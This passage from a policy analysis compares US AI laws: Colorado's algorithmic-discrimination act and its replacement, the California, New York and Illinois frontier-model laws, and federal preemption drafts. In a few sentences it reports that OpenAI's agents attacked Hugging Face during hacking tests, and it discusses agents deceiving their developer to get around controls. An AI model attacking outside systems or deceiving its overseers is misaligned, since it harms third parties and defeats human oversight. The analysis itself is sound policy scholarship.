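Either law would help with the mistaken eviction record. The applicant would learn that the software had played a part, find out where its data came from and get the error corrected. The replacement is better than the 2024 act in one respect, because it spells out what "meaningful human review" involves. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not simply defer to the software. But the landlord has to provide this review only if it is commercially reasonable, and a landlord with hundreds of applicants per apartment might say that it isn't.

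She cannot change the weight on old debts by correcting an error, because her debts are real, and the replacement does not entitle her to change a score or a prediction. She also cannot see how the software scored anyone else, so she might receive an accurate explanation and never suspect that the software rejects Black applicants more often. The 2024 act made the landlord responsible for looking for that pattern. A careless landlord might have done this badly, but the attorney general could have demanded the assessment and asked why.

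If she did suspect discrimination, she could sue under Colorado's existing civil-rights law, as she could have before the rewrite. The rewrite helps her somewhat by confirming that the landlord and the vendor can both be liable, each according to its share of the fault, and by voiding contract terms that would make one cover the other's discrimination. This gives vendors a financial reason to test their products. Companies must also keep compliance records for three years. But she would first need some reason to think that the software treated other people differently.

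### The case for the rewrite

Polis called the new law "a model for the rest of the country", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. He said replacing the old one would boost innovation. Supporters also argued that it balances consumer protection with flexibility for business, according to ColoradoBiz's *Colorado signs AI and regulatory reform bills to boost business climate* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws, according to Wilson's *These tech regulation laws passed the Colorado Legislature this year* (2026), so the rewrite was not simply a victory for the original law's opponents.

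Their position has some merit. An impact assessment that a company writes about itself and shows to nobody may achieve little, and a small firm would still have to pay someone to write it. An explanation goes to a person with a strong interest in reading it. The new law also dropped the small-business exemption, so it covers more landlords and employers than the old law's full set of duties would have.

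Explanations of individual decisions are badly suited to finding discrimination, which often shows up only when someone compares many decisions. Colorado dropped the duty to look for it after the Trump administration had already dropped the equivalent duty for federal agencies and turned away from cases based on discriminatory results. Any one of these checks might have caught discrimination that the others missed.

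Enforcement also looks limited. A violation can cost up to $20,000, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), but the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees.

The new law, which consists mainly of notice requirements, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's pending challenge could still delay it. Weiser's department published interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The department said it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, was not satisfied, because a statement of priorities does not bind future enforcement.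 On the Chamber's behalf, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. He also objected that the department had not estimated the cost of compliance.

### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Other states also had to choose between making companies look for discrimination and waiting for someone to prove it. Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094 in early 2025, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and required impact assessments, much like Colorado's law. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that existing laws already prohibited discrimination and that the bill would burden startups in particular. Existing laws do prohibit discrimination, but the bill's purpose was to uncover violations of them.

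An early draft of Texas's bill resembled Colorado's act, but the law that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 instead prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and says that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The law would probably not help the applicant in the tenant example, because neither the vendor nor the landlord meant to exclude Black tenants. The vendor gave weight to old debts because it thought they predicted unpaid rent, and the landlord bought the product to save time.

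An intent requirement appeals to legislatures that want to condemn discrimination without making companies analyze their results. It also fits the Trump administration's view that the law should address deliberate discrimination. But such a law will mostly catch people who put their motives in writing.

In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney's bills passed the Senate in 2024 and 2025 and died in the House both times. The main obstacle was again a Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, who feared that the state would drive AI businesses away. The legislature took up a new bill, SB 5, in 2026. Polis and Lamont were already resisting in 2024, when Biden was still president, so Trump's preemption campaign cannot explain their resistance that year.

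### California's rules about work

California made some of its progress through agency rules, without a new statute. Civil Rights Council rules in force since October 2025 clarify that the state's ban on job discrimination applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. The state's privacy agency adopted separate rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care. From January 2027, businesses must notify people before using such technology and, in many cases, must let them opt out.

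In California, Assembly Bill 1018, a general bill on automated decisions, stalled in 2025. The legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems and barred them from relying only on such a system to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. A narrower measure, which bans firing decisions made by AI alone, became law on September 30, 2026.

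The labor version of the agenda had passed where the general version had stalled. It has an advantage over Colorado's approach because a worker does not have to belong to a particular group to benefit. A delivery driver dismissed by a system because of a faulty GPS reading has been wronged whatever his race. Such a rule is also hard for opponents to portray as "woke".

But a ban on AI-only decisions does not address much of the ethics camp's original concern. An employer can still consult a biased score as long as a person makes the final decision, and a manager who approves 200 dismissals in an afternoon provides little safeguard. Colorado's definition of meaningful review, which requires training, authority and evidence, would be a useful addition to any law of this kind.

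### Where safety groups stood

There is little evidence that safety groups campaigned for these bills. The clearest is the May 2025 letter against the federal moratorium, in which Encode and ARI joined civil-rights groups in defending state laws on discrimination. But the moratorium also threatened Encode's and ARI's own priorities, and signing the letter did not commit them to lobbying for Colorado's act or opposing its replacement.

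There is even less evidence of rivalry. Musk, whose foundation had once been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, signed the institute's pause letter in 2023, and in 2026 his company sued to stop the best-known state law against algorithmic discrimination. The lawsuit is poor evidence of the institute's own position, though ethics advocates who had always distrusted the pause letter may feel vindicated by it.

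Indifference among safety groups seems the most likely explanation, and the laws' contents make it understandable. Colorado's 2024 act applied to both simple scoring programs and the most advanced models if someone used them to decide who got a job or a home. None of its duties depended on how capable a system was or whether it could escape its developer's control. A safety group with a small staff had little reason to spend a legislative session working on it.

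Both camps had reason to like one provision of the 2024 act, a defense for companies that fixed their own violations. It rewarded red-teaming and compliance with NIST's framework, which could have given thousands of ordinary businesses a reason to learn methods that safety researchers also want them to use. The replacement dropped both the defense and the duty of care.

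## State laws on frontier AI and why they fared better

The safety camp's state laws have done better than Colorado's. California's governor vetoed the first major bill in September 2024, but California, New York and Illinois have since each placed duties on companies that develop frontier models, the most powerful AI models. These laws affect only a handful of companies, but the vetoed bill did too, so their narrow reach alone does not explain their success.

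### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same number as in Biden's reporting rule. It also covered some modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million.

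Developers would have had to safeguard against catastrophic harm, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to switch off any model they controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

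The bill passed the Assembly 49–15. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thought it would harm innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley also opposed it, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message (Newsom, 2024) that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting. This second objection is close to the ethics camp's view of risk, and Colorado's 2024 act rests on the same idea. Newsom added that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. So in California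 in September 2024, bills on present harms were doing better than bills on catastrophic ones.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that rules about use come too late, because once a company has built a dangerous model, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone on what the model itself does. This argument is convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less so for tenant-screening software, which does no harm until a landlord uses it.

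Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It followed the recommendations of an expert group he had convened after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects a model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a danger.

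SB 53 fixed neither of the problems with scope that Newsom had described. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and imposes most duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its requirements also do not depend on whether a model makes critical decisions. The legislature conceded in the bill that models from smaller companies might one day need another law. Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047's scope therefore do not explain why he signed SB 53, and the more important change was in what companies had to do.

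SB 53 shared some backers with SB 1047. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) was a joint release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (later renamed Encode) and Economic Security California Action, an economic-justice group. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the last two also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

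In California, an outside sponsor usually helps draft a bill and campaign for it, so sponsoring this bill together was closer to joint action than signing the same letter. But none of the sponsors was among the research institutes that had criticized the pause letter in 2023.

SB 53 included something for people outside the safety camp. It set up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to be "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Labor organizations get three seats, and three more go to people such as ethicists and consumer advocates. But the group can start work only if the legislature funds it.

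### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a few months before SB 53 became law. According to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the New York bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

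Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended text also omits the ban on releasing dangerous models.

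The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by the companies the law covers. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. For a company with billions in revenue, that power may matter more than a $1 million fine.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on what it finds. It must see unredacted documents, but the public gets a redacted report.

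Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as versions of the same template. The Illinois column below follows the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, meaning the text as amended on its way through the legislature.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
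|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Published and reviewed yearly | Same, but described "in detail" | Same, from 2028 |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
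| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Support and opposition | Anthropic backed it; other companies were divided | An industry-funded super PAC later campaigned against its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores | Bipartisan; passed 110–0 and 52–5 |

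All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Discrimination does not fit this definition, however many people it affects. If a frontier model turned down a million loan applicants because of their race, these laws would not require its developer to report it.

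### California's audit bills

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills that could be useful to both camps. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems, according to CIO Dive.

The two legislators had amended their bills that June so that the bills would work together, MLex reported. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813, and many safety groups supported it.

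The case for SB 813 drew on the concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety advocates. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites investigations of COMPAS, a program that rated Black defendants as more likely to reoffend than comparable white defendants, and of a Twitter tool that favored white faces when cropping photos. It then quotes Anthropic on the need to test frontier models.

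The June version of the bill would have created a commission to write standards for checking whether any AI system complied with state law, and stricter standards for systems that went beyond the minimum. An auditor could have applied the first to a hiring program and the second to a model capable of hacking.

Under Arnold and Toner's truce, legislators still had to choose between the two camps' audits. A general system would let them postpone that choice, but someone would still have to decide which standards to write first, and the sponsor and many of the supporters came from the safety side.

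SB 813 does not require companies to hire anyone. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the signed version as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. A company with a biased or dangerous product can decline an assessment.

Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. This was a reasonable objection to AB 1405's auditor registry on its own, but SB 813 was partly an answer to it. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investment organization, supported the two bills as complementary parts of one system.

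### How many companies each kind of law reaches

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use in training, so the number of companies with full duties under the frontier laws is uncertain. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim use Epoch AI's estimates to compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI with California's threshold. These five companies are the most likely to meet both the computing and revenue tests, particularly because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies. Adding Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and a few foreign developers might bring the total to about a dozen. Regulators in New York and Illinois will have to publish lists of the companies that register, which should give a better count.

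The revenue test would let a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell train the world's most powerful model without publishing a safety framework. The laboratory would still have to provide a basic report when it released the model, and to report serious incidents.

A law on algorithmic discrimination covers far more businesses than a frontier law. The United States has roughly six million companies with employees, and Colorado, with a little under 2% of the country's population, probably has about 100,000 of them. If one in 20 used software that scored job applicants, Colorado's 2024 act would have covered about 5,000 employers, or more than 400 for every company with full duties under a frontier law. Landlords, lenders, insurers, hospitals and schools would add many more.

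This calculation is rough, but even if the true share were one in 200 employers, Colorado alone would have about 500 of them.

The frontier laws may also affect other businesses indirectly. Airia (2026), which has a commercial interest because it sells AI governance software, expects developers to pass some obligations on to them through contracts. But a contract with OpenAI will not make a landlord check whether tenant-screening software rejects a disproportionate number of Black applicants.

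### Why did the frontier laws do better?

Bills on training frontier models cover few companies, so a local hospital or property manager has no reason to oppose them. The main frontier developers are also headquartered outside Illinois and New York, so legislators there were mostly regulating other states' companies. Newsom had more to lose, and he began the case in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

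Covering only a few companies helps a bill pass, but it is neither enough nor necessary. A dozen large companies can lobby very effectively, as they did against SB 1047. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone became law even though it applies to a great many employers.

Lighter duties explain more of the state laws' success. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed, shared an author, a computing threshold and two sponsors. But SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the required safeguards and the liability for harm. Hochul likewise signed RAISE only after a deal to weaken it.

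Colorado's discrimination law followed the same course as California's frontier legislation, with an ambitious 2024 measure failing and a more modest one replacing it. The frontier laws' record looks better partly because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which made SB 53 look like progress. Colorado had already enacted its ambitious version, so the replacement looks like a retreat.

Even a light bill can fail, as one did in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, much as SB 53 does. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he withdrew the bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back. A withdrawal is weaker evidence than a defeat, because legislators withdraw bills for many reasons. But the bill did not pass even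 though it was modest, there were few companies to regulate and Fiefia belonged to the majority party.

Light duties are a weaker explanation for Illinois, which added audits and still passed its law with no votes against it in the House. Since 2025 the frontier laws have become somewhat stricter, while Colorado has made its act less strict. Support from AI companies may be part of the reason. Anthropic backed SB 53, although it said it would prefer a consistent federal approach, and it had argued since 2024 that outside testing should be legally required. Opponents find it harder to call a rule unworkable when a company that would have to follow it is asking for it. No major vendor of hiring or tenant-screening software seems to have backed Colorado's act.

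Companies are more likely to endorse what they already do, though, so their support is partly a result of light duties. Industry's position also does not always decide a bill's outcome. SB 1047 failed despite Musk's backing, and the trade associations' opposition did not stop SB 813.

Hostility to disparate-impact law explains some of the remaining difference. It gave the Justice Department an argument against Colorado that would be hard to use against a law about biological weapons and hacking. It also helps explain why Texas's law covers only intentional discrimination. Republicans can support a frontier law without endorsing anything their party calls "woke". Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), for example, presented SB 315 to voters as standards for leading AI companies.

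However, this hostility cannot be the whole explanation. The Democratic governors of Colorado and Connecticut resisted discrimination bills mostly because of the cost to business. Frontier laws also faced opposition from Trump's advisers. Sacks attacked Anthropic over California's SB 53, and the exemptions in Trump's plan for a preemption law did not cover frontier models. SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors, and the state Senate's final vote was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

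The 2026 incidents came too late to explain most of the state laws' success. SB 53 and RAISE were already law, and Pritzker signed SB 315 a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Only the two audit bills reached a governor afterwards. McNerney tied his bill, SB 813, to the news when Newsom signed it, saying people had learned that week that advanced AI systems "pose real threats to humanity". The incidents may have helped the bill, which created a voluntary framework, but the Senate had approved it 31–7 before the attack.

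### Do these laws require anything new?

From the ethics camp's point of view, an obvious criticism of the frontier laws is that they only write into law what the laboratories already do. The legislatures all but acknowledged this in SB 53 and RAISE, which both include a finding that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice. In 2023, DAIR had called for disclosure of training data and accountability for what products do to people. The laws provide neither, and mostly require a company to describe its own approach to safety and follow it.

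A related objection is that the laws leave out some harms. Drawing on legal scholarship, Migineishvili and colleagues warn that risk regulation tends to assume a technology's adoption is inevitable and can overlook harms that are hard to measure, including many that fall on marginalized groups. They were writing about state AI committees, but the warning also applies to the frontier laws, which count injuries and property damage but not unfair decisions.

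Safety advocates reply that, according to the same legislative finding, not every developer reports consistently or in enough detail. Before SB 53, a company that abandoned a promise to test its models risked only embarrassment. It can now be penalized for violating its own framework or making misleading statements about it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires developers to report certain incidents. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), Illinois's audits replace self-reported compliance with independent verification.

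This is a good answer to the claim that the laws change nothing, but it does not fully answer the criticism. Under all three laws, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois's auditor checks whether a company's internal controls work and whether it has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. A company that promises little can therefore pass the audit more easily than one that promises more. A $1 million penalty is also small for companies this size, although a public lawsuit over broken safety promises would hurt them more.

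The incident rules are also too narrow, even by the safety camp's standards, because they leave it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Most reportable events involve death, injury or enormous damage, and the attack killed nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report it if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the rule excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI was testing hacking ability rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

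Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also concluded that disclosure is not enough. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, he wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and proposed letting the government block the release of models that fail safety tests. This would restore something like the power that New York removed from RAISE. He wants the tests to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse, but he does not list discrimination.

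## Trading state powers for federal safety rules

Amodei's proposal to let the government block unsafe models would need an act of Congress, and any federal AI law was likely to preempt some state law. In late 2025 two policy writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, proposed a deliberate trade in which Congress would override a broad range of state AI laws and, in return, regulate the most powerful models. Safety groups would gain a federal law, while civil-rights groups and unions could lose state laws and gain nothing. Between June and November 2026, members of Congress produced three versions of such a trade, each taking less power from the states than the one before.

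### Who would pay for the bargain

Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, published a proposal that would have written California's SB 53 into federal law. Leicht responded a week later in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He thought safety groups would want more, since they already had SB 53 and did not think it was in much danger. He suggested some testing of models before release, or light regulation of the companies themselves. The preemption would cover frontier AI laws and other subjects on which differing state rules seemed especially burdensome.

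Leicht based his case on a forecast that voters would care more and more about AI's effects on jobs and children, which would strengthen unions and child-safety groups and push both accelerationists and safety advocates to the margins. Safety advocates had found it easy to oppose the moratorium alongside unions and child-safety groups, but a union has no particular reason to support a bill about runaway AI if it can get one about layoffs instead. Safety advocates might persuade their allies to add a clause on testing to a child-safety bill, but Leicht doubted that the allies would defend the clause if industry demanded its removal. He concluded that safety advocates and accelerationists should make a deal while both still had some influence.

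Leicht openly wanted the preemption to be broader than the new regulation, and he warned safety advocates against adding provisions on current harms because these would make the deal less attractive to accelerationists. Under such a deal, a federal law that did not deal with hiring could override a state's law on biased hiring software.

Leicht knew that negotiating would hurt safety groups' relations with their allies, and he recommended that they start in private. Those most committed to the coalition could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. A civil-rights group that read his article would have had good reason to worry about what its partners were saying in private, though such tactics may be ordinary in Washington.

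The White House also wanted preemption. On March 20, 2026, it published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That phrase describes what industry wanted from the trade much better than what safety advocates wanted. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised the framework's urgency and warned against an "overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk".

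CCIA had estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue its economist expected from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

### The draft of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, moved her. On June 4, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

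The draft's safety rules resembled those of California, New York and Illinois. Frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and hire an independent auditor every six months. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have licensed the auditors. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, whose current appropriation is $15 million, and let state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the U.S. attorney general.

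Charlie Bullock, who works on AI safety at the Institute for Law & AI, considered this the best federal framework yet proposed. He wanted federal rules for audits, for example, because Illinois lets AI companies pick and pay their own auditors and leaves the method to "generally accepted" standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for this business by causing companies as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of auditors who were too lenient. It could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks. xAI satisfies California's law with a framework that Bullock calls "barebones".

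In exchange, the draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws on how people use AI, as well as general laws on civil rights, labor, copyright and privacy.

The draft would have given the ethics camp a little on labor and nothing on discrimination. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, employers would have had to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. None of the sections listed in the summary addresses biased decisions. The draft would also have ordered a study of government pressure on AI companies to restrict speech, an old Republican complaint. Outside fellows doing AI work for federal agencies would have had to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental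 functions, which looks like a response to the controversy over fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid.

### Where development ends

How much power the states would have lost depended mostly on how the draft defined "development". The definition covered what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". It also said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another requiring watermarks on AI-generated media. The federal replacement for the watermark requirements was a set of voluntary standards, so on that subject the draft would have worked like a three-year moratorium.

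Bullock thought courts would go further than Trahan's office suggested. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but judges interpreting similar phrases have considered a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. He cited a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California argued that it was only regulating sales. The Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouse operations. A court might likewise treat a state law about offering chatbots to children as a rule about development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

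On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new law on automated decisions, some of California's privacy rules on such decisions, and Texas's AI law, which a Republican legislature had passed. It might also have displaced laws on children's chatbots. The AI Governance Handbook predicted that chatbot laws would survive because the draft did not apply after deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* takes a position between the two, noting that many state laws place duties on both developers and deployers without clearly separating development from deployment.

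With lawyers this divided, state legislators would have struggled to know which bills were still worth passing. The uncertainty also threatened the ethics camp's laws more than the safety camp's, because a frontier law that was lost would at least have a federal replacement.

### The campaign against Trahan

The safety groups that commented on the draft opposed it, although it contained much of what they had asked for. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws already did far more for children and consumers.

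ARI went further and ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling" and kept states from responding to new harms. In ARI's statement, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, MacKenzie lists laws protecting artists, children and civil rights as at stake. The statement also says that ARI had spent the previous month working with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Design It For Us, Encode and Massachusetts Indivisible to gather thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters.

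The advertisements cited harms that had little to do with the safety camp's usual concerns. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, they ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft and admits some bias, so his description is probably not the most charitable.

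ARI was partly right about civil rights. The draft would have left general discrimination law alone, so a rejected tenant could still have sued. But it threatened newer duties on the companies that build decision software. Those duties can help such a tenant find out that she has a case. An advertisement suggesting that Congress is about to abolish civil-rights enforcement blurs this distinction, but ARI did identify protections that the ethics camp could have lost.

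Opposition came from well beyond the safety groups. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer advocates almost universally rejected the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics of the preemption clause. Its examples include no civil-rights organization, which makes ARI's use of civil rights in its advertisements more striking. Two business associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

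Leicht thought the safety groups' campaign would do more damage than the loss of one bill, which he doubted would have passed anyway. A politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with unions or privacy advocates on other matters might otherwise try a compromise, but after seeing what happened to Trahan, might avoid the subject. The warning is fair, although members of Congress who propose to override their own state's laws should probably expect ads opposing them.

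### The FRONTIER Act

On June 12, eight days after the draft's release, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and given the company no proper way to contest the decision. He took no position on whether the danger justified the action.

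The sponsors split their draft into separate bills that summer. A single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The same three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the main safety provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations:

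- Every such company must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- Companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have also spent at least $1 billion developing AI in the past three years must follow a published safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must keep an independent organization on hand to assess continuously whether their precautions are adequate.

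The state laws don't cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue. The spending test covers some of them, but a laboratory with almost no sales would still be exempt.

If one of these organizations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development or use, for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a renewable final one. The company could demand that the government justify the order at a hearing, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. This would give the government roughly the power Amodei had asked for, and a procedure to replace the kind of improvisation Bullock complained about.

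The preemption clause also became much narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Other provisions preserve general laws, rules for those who deploy and use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' control over their own purchases. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

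SB 53 was already in force, so its duties may not count as "new" under the clause. A company could argue that the word means any duty beyond the federal ones, which fits the sponsors' stated aim, while California could argue that it covers only future laws. It is also unclear whether the reference to audits covers only those for catastrophic risk. If it covered every outside audit of an AI developer, a state could not require the maker of hiring software to have the software tested for racial bias. According to the summary, preemption should match the subjects the bill regulates, which supports the narrower reading, but civil-rights groups would be wise to get that reading written into the bill.

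In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with helping to turn the draft into a better-targeted bill. On July 28, Trahan's office quoted nine organizations, not including CCIA, praising the bill.

### Three state laws under three proposals

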